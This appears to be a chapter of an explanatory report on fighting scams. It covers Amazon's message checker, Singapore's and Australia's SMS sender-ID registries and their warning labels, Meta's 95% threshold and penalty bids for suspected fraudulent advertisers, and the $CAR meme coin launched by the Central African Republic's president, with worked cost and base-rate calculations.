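Amazon offers other ways to check a message. Its Message Center keeps a log of its contacts with each customer, and anyone, with or without an account, can forward a suspicious email to an Amazon address and get a verdict in reply. Whittaker (2026), in *PSA*, notes that major banks, financial platforms and some health providers offer similar checks. But people have to know these checks exist and find them without relying on the message, since a scammer can include a fake address for checking.

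Amazon has not published how often its scam detection tool gives each answer or how often it is wrong. When AARP's *What to Know About Amazon’s New Scam Detection Tool* asked it about an email that AARP had made up, it replied that the email was a scam. That was reasonable, but it was a stronger claim than the one in Amazon's announcement, which is only that a message doesn't appear to match. If a customer gets the time or the sender's name slightly wrong, a genuine message may fail to match, and calling it a scam would be a false positive from the source that people have most reason to believe.

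The tool also helps only people who already have doubts. Amy Nofziger, who runs AARP's support for fraud victims, told AARP that a gut feeling that something is a scam is probably right, but that depends on how common scams are among the messages in question. NEST-Phish participants were about 6.7 times as likely to suspect a scam as a genuine message. Suspicions that accurate are right more often than wrong only if more than about 13% of messages are scams. That may well be true of unexpected calls from "Amazon", but hardly of order confirmations.

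A record of sent messages may also leave out genuine notices. Amazon describes its record as covering messages sent by its own teams, and has not said whether it includes the settlement administrator's notices. If it doesn't, a Prime customer who asked about a genuine refund email might have been told that it was not from Amazon.

A message can do harm even if it really comes from the company it names. The FTC's case against Amazon concerned Amazon's own sign-up pages. A scammer can also cause Amazon to send a real message, for example by trying to log in to a customer's account so that Amazon texts the customer a one-time passcode. The scammer then phones the customer to ask for the code. Confirming that the text came from Amazon would not expose the scam.

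## Text messages labelled "Likely-SCAM" when the sender is not registered

Amazon's checking tool helps only customers who doubt a message and think to ask about it. In Singapore, the firms that carry text messages check the sender before delivering a text. Since 31 January 2023, texts sent under a name that isn't on an official register have arrived under the heading "Likely-SCAM", regardless of their wording.

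### How a thief could text as the bank

Organisations often send texts through an aggregator, a company that passes on messages in bulk. The aggregator lets them show a short name, called a sender ID, in place of a phone number. Phones sort texts into threads by this name. OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, explained to its customers that a fraudster who copied the name "OCBC" could therefore place a fake text in the same thread as the bank's real ones. A customer who scrolled up to check the sender would have seen months of genuine messages.

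In late 2021 thieves did this on a large scale. According to OCBC (2022), 790 customers lost S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,300 each, and 80% of the losses occurred between 23 and 30 December. The victims had typed their login details and one-time PINs into phishing websites. OCBC repaid all of them, partly because its own response had fallen short.

### Banks take links out of their texts

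On 19 January 2022, MAS and ABS (2022), the central bank and the banks' trade association, announced that banks would remove clickable links from texts and emails to retail customers within two weeks. Banks also agreed to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new soft token, the app that approves payments, and to set the default threshold for transfer notifications at S$100 or lower. DBS (2022), another large bank, stopped sending non-essential texts.

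This made a link in a text from "the bank" a strong sign of fraud, but other senders kept using them. In April 2022 the Central Provident Fund, the state pension savings scheme, sent people a genuine text with a link, asking them to log in with Singpass, the national digital identity. Techgoondu's *CPF sends SMS about termination of ElderShield* (2022) describes one recipient who logged in and then worried that he had been scammed.

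Thieves can also steal without sending a link. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) describes messages about a pending transaction that needs urgent verification, with a fake hotline to call. The banks had told customers to check suspicious texts by calling the hotline on the bank's website, so calling the fake number is close to the recommended precaution.

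### Registering a name

In August 2021 Singapore piloted a voluntary register, under which people could still receive fake texts that used a registered name, the communications ministry told parliament (MCI, 2022). The SMS Sender ID Registry replaced the pilot in March 2022 and had aggregators block such texts. Membership became compulsory on 31 January 2023 for any organisation that texts Singapore phones under a name.

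*SMS Sender ID Registry*, a guide from the registry's operator, SGNIC, explains how to register a sender ID. An applicant needs a Unique Entity Number, which government agencies issue to companies, charities, societies and religious bodies. A foreign company must register a subsidiary or branch in Singapore to get one. The applicant proves its identity through Corppass, the government's login for organisations, lists the SMS aggregators it uses, and applies for the sender IDs it wants.

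SGNIC assigns names first come, first served. Under SGNIC's *Sender ID Rules of Registration*, it refuses generic names such as "OTP" and names that suggest a link with the government, and it may ask for proof if a name doesn't match the applicant's business. It sends approved names to the participating aggregators every week. The whole process takes about 19 days, and the aggregators then treat texts as follows:

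| How someone sends the text | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Under a registered name, from its owner's account with a participating aggregator | It arrives under that name. |
| Under a registered name, from someone else's account | The aggregator blocks it. |
| Under an unregistered name | It arrives labelled "Likely-SCAM". |
| From an ordinary mobile number | It arrives under the number, because the scheme doesn't cover it. |
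| Through iMessage or another internet service | It arrives as usual, again outside the scheme. |

Senders pay to register their names. SGNIC's *Overview of SMS Sender ID Registry* lists a set-up fee of S$545 and an annual fee of S$218 per name, so an organisation with one name pays S$763 in its first year. The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), had earlier changed the fee from S$1,000 for up to ten names to S$200 for each name. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Relevance of ScamShield Mobile App*, the change was meant to keep registration affordable for smaller organisations. It lowered the fee for organisations with fewer than five names and raised it for those with more than five.

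The total cost of registration is modest. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) counted more than 1,200 organisations with over 2,600 names in January 2023, or roughly 2.2 names each. A later IMDA summary put the number of organisations at close to 4,000 by December 2023. If they also averaged 2.2 names each, they would pay about S$1.9 million a year at current prices, after S$2.2 million in set-up fees. The OCBC thieves stole seven times that yearly amount in a few weeks. The cost estimate leaves out staff time, the price of opening a Singapore branch and the trouble that labels cause for people who receive genuine texts.

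### Urgent banks and dishonest registrants

Aggregators apply the "Likely-SCAM" label based only on the sender's name and account, so urgent wording can't trigger it. A registered bank can threaten to close a customer's account within 24 hours, and its text will still arrive under its own name. If Harrow Valley Water registered its name in Singapore, its invented bill would reach customers, but a thief's word-for-word copy sent under the same name would not.

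This protection covers only the label. Phone networks also scan texts for signs of fraud and block links that people have reported, so these filters could still catch a genuine text.

The registration rules cover the length, ownership and decency of a name, and SGNIC does not check whether the sender's messages are true. The investment firm that promises 4% a month could register. Gmail's programme for campaigns and identity checks on advertisers have the same limitation. Registration does give the police a company to investigate, which probably deters some fraudsters.

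SGNIC warns that scammers have also taken over poorly secured SMS accounts belonging to registered organisations and sent texts from them. These texts pass every check in the scheme and, like the fake OCBC texts, appear in the organisation's genuine thread. SGNIC suggests that organisations use two-factor login and ask their aggregator to cap how many texts they can send in a day.

### Genuine texts under the label

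IMDA meant the label to be temporary. Its *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* compares the label to a spam bin and sets a period of around six months for it, to allow for organisations that were slow to register. Aggregators were then to block messages from unregistered names. But according to the text carrier iBASIS (2023), IMDA confirmed on 31 July 2023 that it would keep the label and not start blocking. SGNIC's rules still describe labelling.

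Labelling unregistered texts instead of blocking them makes sense, because some contain login codes that people need to get into their accounts, and a labelled code still works.

The label appeared on genuine texts from the first day. Okta, which handles logins for other companies, found it on its own one-time passcodes, according to a notice quoted by the forum user jdspt in *SMS OTPs delivered to Singapore-based users have been labelled as "Likely-SCAM"* (2023). The Star's *Some users in SG confused as SMSes from legitimate firms get flagged* (2023) lists other labelled texts from the travel site Trip.com, the games platform Steam and two insurers.

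IMDA's figures on registrants and scam cases show how many organisations registered late, but not how many genuine texts were labelled. About 2,800 of the nearly 4,000 registrants in December 2023, or 70%, had joined since January. Any that texted customers under a sender name before registering would have had those messages labelled. The share of genuine texts labelled was probably much lower than 70%, since the largest senders had the most reason to register early.

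Registered organisations can also get the label because of administrative mistakes unrelated to fraud. Names are case-sensitive, so an organisation that registered "PineApple" and texts as "PineAPPLE" may have its messages labelled or blocked. The same can happen if it starts texting before its approval takes effect, or if a contractor sends the text under its own unregistered name.

Late registrants eventually register, but a foreign company with a few Singapore customers may never think a local branch worth the expense. *Why am I still receiving SMS from "Likely-SCAM" Sender ID?*, a help page for the government's anti-scam app, ScamShield, says labelled texts may contain legitimate information, such as login codes from a foreign business. The app therefore filters texts for suspicious content or a suspected sender, not just because they have the label.

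### What readers do with the label

Tan Zhi Liang, a financial adviser, had just bought flights to South Korea when Trip.com's booking confirmation arrived labelled "Likely-SCAM". He thought he had paid a scam site until he looked up his booking and found it. The label made him check, as IMDA wanted, but it also left him anxious for a few minutes. He knew where to look because he had bought a ticket. An unexpected text from an insurer would be harder to check if it carried the same label.

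The label also replaces the sender's name, so readers cannot see who a text is supposed to be from unless the message includes the name. They have to judge the text by its content, which the scheme avoids relying on. Labelled texts also appear in the same thread, so a real login code may appear next to a fake parcel notice.

People who log in to an unregistered foreign service have to use codes marked "Likely-SCAM", and each code that works gives them a reason to ignore the label. Axelsson's evidence suggests that most people would stop trusting the label if half of the labelled texts were genuine. The scheme could cause this by succeeding, because fewer scams would leave genuine texts as a larger share of those labelled. In an invented example, the label goes on 600 scams and 400 genuine texts a day, a precision of 60%. If scammers then send 90% fewer texts under unregistered names and half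 of the genuine texts move to registered names, the label goes on 60 scams and 200 genuine texts, and its precision falls to 23%.

Official advice varies with the sender. *What does it mean when I receive an SMS labelled as "Likely-SCAM"?*, from the government employment agency WSG, tells people to ignore labelled texts that claim to come from WSG. This is sound because a government agency should be using a registered name. ScamShield advises ignoring a labelled text if its content isn't relevant to the reader. That makes sense for a login code but less so for a bill, since a fake bill can seem very relevant.

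### How much of the fall came from the registry

IMDA has published three figures for the fall in text message scams. In August 2022, when just over 120 organisations had joined the registry, IMDA (2022) reported that cases had declined "threefold" compared with the three months before it opened. In January 2023, it reported a 64% fall between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. It later reported a 70% fall in the three months after registration became compulsory.

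The first two comparisons start around the time of the OCBC scam. By 30 January 2022, OCBC had seen no fraudulent transactions from it for several weeks, so that wave had ended before the registry opened in March. Banks had also removed their links and slowed account changes before the registry opened.

The share of reported scams that came by text supports this reading. It was 10% in 2021 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2022. If total reports had stayed level, a 64% fall to 8% would put the share at around 22% in late 2021, more than twice the year's average. Much of the early fall was therefore probably a return from an unusual peak, and the registry could have contributed little to it.

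The 70% fall is better evidence because compulsory registration was the main new measure. Banks had dropped links a year earlier, and the networks had started scanning texts in 2022.

IMDA doesn't state the comparison period, and three months is short, but the registry probably caused much of this later fall. Separate counts of scam texts sent under names and from ordinary numbers would test this, because the registry should have reduced only the first group.

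Totals for all scams, from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), can't settle the question:

| First half of | Scam cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | S$342.1 million |
| 2023 | 22,853 | S$309.4 million |
| 2024 | 26,563 | S$522.4 million |
| 2025 | 19,644 | S$500.2 million |
| 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million |

Scam cases rose by about 9,300 between the first halves of 2022 and 2023, as registration became compulsory. At 8% of reports, texts would have accounted for only about 1,100 cases in the first half of 2022, so ending them all would have offset little of the rise. Scammers switching from texts to other channels cannot explain the rise either, because a scam that moves from a text to WhatsApp leaves the total unchanged.

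### Where the scams went

There is good evidence that some fraud moved to internet messaging. Marketing-Interactive's *SG orders Apple and Google to roll out anti-spoofing fixes* reports that the home affairs ministry has said so. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post noted that the registry doesn't cover iMessage or Google Messages. In November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to stop people posing as government agencies on those services.

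Scammers continued to pose as couriers, and the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Resurgence Of Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies* (2026) reported a new wave in November. The police describe iMessages from overseas numbers or from email addresses made of random characters. The messages claim that a parcel has an invalid address and ask for a small redelivery fee. They don't show a convincing sender name, so their source looks much less credible than that of the fake OCBC texts, but people still fall for them.

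Messaging platforms were the most common contact method in the first half of 2026, at 27.6% of cases. Phone calls accounted for 9.7%, after falling 49.1% in a year, so scammers do not seem to have moved to calls. Since December 2022, networks have also blocked overseas calls that imitate Singapore numbers. IMDA says international calls showing Singapore's prefix fell from around 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same period of 2023.

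Scammers who can get SIM cards can still send texts from ordinary mobile numbers. Since February 2026, Singapore has limited each person to ten postpaid cards across all networks. The digital ministry, MDDI, reports that the authorities disrupted 77,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of the year and that 11 million potential scam texts were stopped. Scammers clearly still use texts, but without comparable earlier figures, it is unclear whether they have moved from sender names to mobile numbers.

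The register has worked well for "gov.sg", the name all government agencies have used for their texts since July 2024. MDDI counts 391 million such texts, none of them a scam, and says 84% of the public recognise the name. Since 2 November 2026 the police have also phoned people from a single number and followed the call with a "gov.sg" text, according to CNA's *Police to use single caller ID 6000 0999 from Nov 2* (2026). This way, a registered text name can also help people trust a phone call.

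### Australia's "Unverified" label

Australia's register of sender names began on 1 July 2026. Phone companies must replace an unregistered name with "Unverified" and group such texts in one thread, according to *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026), an announcement by the communications regulator, ACMA. Phone companies don't block these texts, and there is no cut-off date for registration. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties of up to A$250,000 per contravention.

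"Unverified" is a better label than "Likely-SCAM" because the phone company knows only that nobody has registered the sender's name, and "Unverified" stays accurate however many of the labelled texts are genuine. ACMA tells readers that a text with this label may come from a legitimate business or a scammer, and that they should stop and think before following a link. But the milder word may worry fewer of the people who are about to lose money.

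Small organisations have the most to lose from either label, since their customers are less likely to recognise their texts without a name. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) warned them that their messages would share a thread with potential scams. Phone companies register names for their customers and, according to ACMA (2025), must verify that each customer has a legitimate reason to use the name, such as a matching business name or trademark. Phone companies that join the scheme can offer names only to organisations with an Australian Business Number.

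A club or charity without that number can text from an ordinary phone number instead, which the new rules don't affect, according to 1stream's *SMS Sender ID changes from 1 July 2026*. Its messages avoid the label but look like texts from a stranger. If the number accepts calls, a member who doubts a message can at least ring it and see who answers.

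## Facebook and Instagram ads: a 95% threshold for bans

Most advertisers on Facebook and Instagram have not had to show who they are, unlike organisations in Singapore and Australia that want a name to appear as the sender of their texts. An ordinary user account was enough to buy most ads, and anyone could open one with an email address or phone number and an unchecked name and birth date. Meta, which owns both platforms, relied on software to estimate how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster.

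In November and December 2025, Reuters used internal company documents to describe what Meta did with those estimates. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce the stories, which won an award for reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Likely fraudsters who scored lower could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions, a surcharge Meta called "penalty bids".

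### How many scam ads people saw

A December 2024 document estimates that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another estimates that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Around 3.5 billion people use Meta's apps daily, so the average user saw about four of these ads a day. Meta earned roughly an eighth of a cent each time it showed one.

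Meta had also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

A fall in reports may not mean a fall in fraud, because people may stop reporting if Meta doesn't act. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. For this reason, Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much the decline is worth celebrating.

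### What a 95% threshold implies

Under the cost rule from the first section, a platform should ban an advertiser when the probability of fraud exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the harm from banning an honest advertiser and C_FN is the harm from leaving a fraudster in place. A 95% threshold is therefore right only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a missed fraudster.

Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% probability of fraud, and the probabilities are accurate. Then about 900 are fraudsters and 100 are honest. Meta would let all 1,000 keep advertising, which makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is worse than leaving nine fraudsters in business.

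That is hard to believe if you count everybody's losses. If a wrongful ban costs a small business $10,000, the threshold implies that a missed fraudster costs users only about $526 in total, and a single victim can lose far more than that. To make a profit, fraudsters also have to take more from victims than they spend on ads. The $7 billion a year in revenue therefore suggests that victims lost more than that, though some of the suspect advertisers may have been honest and some of the fraudsters may have lost money.

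The ratio of 19 assumes that the alternative to a ban is doing nothing, but Meta charged suspected scammers more for ads. If these penalty bids prevented half the harm, a ban would prevent only the other half, and the threshold would be right at a ratio of 9.5. If they prevented nine tenths of the harm, the ratio would be about 2, which is plausible. The case for a 95% threshold therefore depends heavily on how well penalty bids work.

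### Whose costs Meta counted

When a fraudster stays, users lose money and Meta earns it. When Meta bans someone, it loses their advertising revenue, whether or not they were honest. If R is that revenue, C_FP the harm to an honest advertiser and C_FN the harm to users, a ban is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} + R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}+R}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Suppose wrongly banning an honest advertiser and failing to ban a fraudster each cost $1,000. If a ban loses Meta no revenue, it is justified when the probability of fraud is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% if a ban loses Meta $500 and to 95% if it loses Meta $900. Once the lost revenue reaches $1,000, no probability short of certainty justifies a ban. A platform that gave no weight to users' losses would never ban anyone to protect them, however strong the evidence. From the public's point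 of view, the revenue lost by banning a fraudster should count as close to zero, since the victims' money pays for the ads.

The reporting does not show that Meta derived the 95% this way, but revenue did affect enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit. A hard limit would have let the team remove at most about 4% of the $3.5 billion that higher-risk scam ads brought in every six months.

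Blocking an honest ad by mistake used up the allowance just as a correct ban did, so the team had reason to act only on its surest cases. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta can raise the 95% threshold to meet revenue targets, but it quotes no document in which Meta did so.

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. The county objects that the share can fall just because total revenue grows. Total revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, so a 7.3% share for all of 2025 would have cut income from scams and banned goods by only about 12%, from $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion.

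### If the scores are wrong

The 19-to-1 ratio also holds only if the scores are calibrated. If only 70% of the advertisers who score 95% are fraudsters, the real threshold is 70%, which is right if a wrongful ban is 2.3 times as bad as a missed fraudster. If 99% of them are fraudsters, the ratio is 99 to 1. Meta has not published the figures needed to check this.

New advertisers are the most likely to get scores that are too low. A 2022 Meta analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Suppose a detector ignores account age and was trained on advertisers of whom one in ten was a fraudster, and it gives a new advertiser a score of 90%. If half of all new advertisers are fraudsters, Elkan's correction for the base rate raises that score to 98.8%, so an advertiser who escaped a ban should have scored well above the 95% threshold.

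The documents also describe a strike system that was more lenient toward big spenders. Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Reuters does not explain how the strikes related to the 95% score. Size alone doesn't justify a higher threshold, because although a larger advertiser loses more from a wrongful ban, a larger fraudster also defrauds more people.

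### The case for caution about bans

Honest small businesses also exaggerate in their ads, and many have no other way to reach their customers. In 2024 Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% of them broke the company's rules. The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand and promotions for fake concert tickets. An honest shop that is closing down might write much the same discount ad. A reviewer can't tell from the ad alone whether the goods or tickets exist, just as ScamBenchmark's annotators couldn't decide some messages from the text alone.

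Wrongful bans can be very expensive. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). After Instagram users in similar trouble contacted *The New York Times*, Meta told them their accounts did follow those rules, according to eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026).

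Another owner, Ching Tan, a wedding florist in Michigan, estimated that she had lost about $10,000 in new business, according to ClickOnDetroit's *She spent 17 years building Oakland County business* (2025). An Australian business owner in News Sniffer's *'No clear explanation'* estimated that she had lost 80% of the bookings she would otherwise have had before the wedding season. Meta had accused both women of child sexual exploitation, not fraud, but businesses lose customers when they lose their accounts, whatever the reason.

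These cases show how much harm a mistake can do, but not how often Meta makes one. They involve user accounts in general, and none is known to have resulted from the 95% rule for advertisers. Meta told *The New York Times* that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from the 13% figure without knowing how many mistakes the staff make.

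Meta can also reduce the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $10,000 and a missed fraudster costs $5,000. The threshold is then 67%. If a person reviewed each appeal within a few days and the cost of a wrongful ban fell to $500, the threshold would be 9%. Better appeals would help honest sellers and justify banning many more suspects. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has written that people whose accounts Meta disables often cannot appeal, or find the process opaque or impractical. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reported in July that Meta said it would respond in two months.

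Keeping suspected scammers active during review has its own risks. Meta gave large Chinese advertising agencies a protection it called "mistake prevention", which kept their flagged ads running until a person reviewed them. That review could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. In a sample from spring 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and over 75% of the spending came from accounts with this kind of protection.

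### How penalty bids work

The highest offer of money does not always win one of Meta's ad auctions. Meta adds a value for the ad's quality, which reflects things such as its relevance to the person who would see it. Santa Clara's complaint gives an example in which an ad with a $2 bid and a $2 quality value beats one with a $3 bid and a 50-cent quality value. Meta has not published how it applies the penalty, but suppose it subtracts a dollar from the suspect's total:

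| Advertiser | Money bid | Quality value | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, before the penalty | $2.00 | $2.00 | none | $4.00 |
| Honest rival | $3.00 | $0.50 | none | $3.50 |
| Suspect, after the penalty | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

The suspect now loses the auction and has to bid more than $2.50 to win. Either fewer people see the ad or the fraudster makes less from each person who does.

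If the scores are reasonably accurate, the surcharge falls mostly on fraudsters and drives out those whose scams barely cover their advertising costs. It may also have an advantage over a ban, because a banned fraudster knows at once and can open a new account, while one who loses more auctions may not know why.

Fraudsters can often afford the surcharge better than honest sellers, though. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $40 and pays $30 to buy and ship it, so it can spend up to $10 on ads for each sale. A fraudster who takes the $40 and ships nothing can spend nearly $40. If both spend $8 and Meta adds $5, the shop loses $3 on every lamp while the fraudster still makes $27. An honest seller whom Meta wrongly suspects may therefore leave before a fraudster does. The fraudsters who can pay most are those who take the most from each victim, so the surcharge may reduce harm by a smaller percentage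 than it reduces the number of ads.

Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. This suggests that penalty bids did some good and were not simply a way to earn more from fraud. But Meta has not released how much either fell, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the bids prevent. Nor has it released the number of honest advertisers who paid the surcharge.

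The case of Beijing Tengze Technology suggests that a large advertiser can pay more to avoid a ban. Meta found in 2024 that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. The company was one of Meta's top 200 advertisers, and Meta charged it higher prices instead of banning it. Meta says it later cut ties. Reuters looked for the company's listed address, in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, and found that the address did not exist.

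Santa Clara County argues that Meta could reject ads it already considers likely scams, and that letting suspects bid raises prices for honest advertisers. This is right if the alternative to a penalty is a ban, but a penalty makes it easier for honest rivals to win than leaving suspects alone does.

### Checking every advertiser's identity

A ban achieves little if the person can sign up again with a new email address. Identity checks make bans harder to escape, so each ban prevents more harm and the threshold for banning can be lower. Google began introducing checks for all its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

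Meta also considered verifying every advertiser. This would cost about $2 billion, according to internal documents described in a December 2025 Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management. Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue ($7.9 billion at 2024 levels) by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. It could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. Some of the lost revenue would come from honest advertisers who could not or would not show documents, and blocking them would be a new kind of false positive. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

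Taiwan's law effectively made it more expensive for Meta to miss a fraudster. From 2024, Taiwanese regulators required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger drops over the following year, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for impersonation ads. These figures can both be true because the ministry counted two types of scam, and Taiwan had also built its own AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. The 29% is the better estimate of what identity checks do alone, at least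 at first.

Some of that gain was offset by harm in other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff concluded that checks in one country moved the harm to others, and that only worldwide checks would avoid this.

One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, which still produced a good deal. Horwitz showed one way around the checks when he rented ad accounts for $30 or less each from smaller agencies, which got them from larger Chinese ones. Meta then ran his test ads, which asked whether people wanted a return of 10% a week, to more than 20,000 users.

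Scammers can also get around identity checks by taking over someone else's account. A thief took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a crypto investment to her friends. One former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four other people lost money before Meta took the account offline. The recruiter estimates that it had been reported over 100 times by then. The thief used ordinary posts rather than ads, but would have benefited from any identity check the recruiter had passed.

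An identity check, like the registers of text senders, can't show whether an offer is honest. Since 2021, Google has addressed the problem more directly in Britain by requiring financial advertisers to show that the financial regulator has authorised them. A licensed firm can still mislead people, but it could lose its licence for doing so.

An internal Meta review concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. The review gave no reasons, so it is unclear how much identity checks contributed. Platformer compares the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 with the 134 million that Meta had removed by November 2025, and suggests that Meta was doing worse. But these totals also depend on how many scam ads each company receives.

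Meta has since expanded its checks on advertisers. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the other 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. Based on 2025 figures, that 10% would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $16 billion Meta had once projected earning from ads for scams and banned goods. The target will therefore help only if Meta is good at identifying low-risk businesses.

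A share of revenue is also a poor measure of small accounts. Sezen Yeşil, a Meta policy director, said in November that half of the company's advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

### Regulators and courts in 2026

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission says that millions of deceptive ads generated billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta neither assessed the risk properly nor gave users adequate tools to report the ads. It suggests that Meta verify advertisers and share warning signs with banks, among other remedies. Meta rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on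 Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them.

If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. In its documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one from November 2024, the revenue from its legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. A fine near the maximum would exceed that revenue.

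In the United States, the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026, followed by Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island, the first state to do so, on October 22, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. The SCAM Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in February, would require social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

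Meta's main defence is Section 230, the US law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation disputes that it applies, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Plaintiffs try to avoid it by arguing that Meta helps make the ads. Horwitz's test gives them some support, because Meta's AI tool offered to rewrite his crypto ad with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income.

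The plaintiffs may still lose. In August a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissing a suit over stock scam ads "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in another case Meta argued its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

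All of these actions concern fraud that Meta let through. If they succeed, missed fraudsters will cost Meta more, while a wrongful ban will still cost it little beyond one advertiser's revenue. Unless regulators also require quick appeals, Meta's cheapest response could then be to ban advertisers on much weaker evidence, which would hurt honest sellers.

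## Crypto tokens launched by heads of state

Identity checks like Meta's work against sellers who hide who they are, but on 9 February 2025 Faustin-Archange Touadéra, president of the Central African Republic, announced a crypto token called $CAR from his own X account. The launch looked so much like a fraud that many people suspected his account had been hacked.

$CAR is a meme coin, a token that people buy because of a joke, a trend or a famous name and that rarely has any use beyond trading. Its developer created it on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token on the Solana blockchain within minutes. A blockchain is a public ledger of payments between crypto accounts, called wallets, but it doesn't show who owns each wallet.

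### Hacked, faked or real

In his post, Touadéra called $CAR "an experiment" that would unite people and support national development. In a video posted soon afterwards, he described it as the country's official meme coin, according to International Business Times' *Did Central African Republic Really Launch Memecoin $CAR?* (2025). Viewers checked the video with Deepware, a free tool that runs four deepfake detectors. The Seferbekov detector gave an 82% likelihood that the video was fake and the Ensemble detector gave 60%, while the other two didn't flag it (ForkLog, 2025).

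The founder of a crypto company then pointed out that someone had registered the project's website, car.meme, only three days before the launch. The registrar, Namecheap, took the site offline as an "abusive service". X suspended the project's news account, and a post on the president's account said the government was working with X to restore it.

The price of $CAR rose steeply and then collapsed. A token's market capitalisation is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. International Business Times gives a peak market capitalisation of $527 million for $CAR, Blockworks' *Central African Republic debuts memecoin managed by state-owned mineral firm* gives over $800 million, and ForkLog gives $1.05 billion. Price-tracking sites are one likely cause of the discrepancy. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them and found that they often report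 different prices for the same token at the same moment, because they draw on different trades and estimate prices differently.

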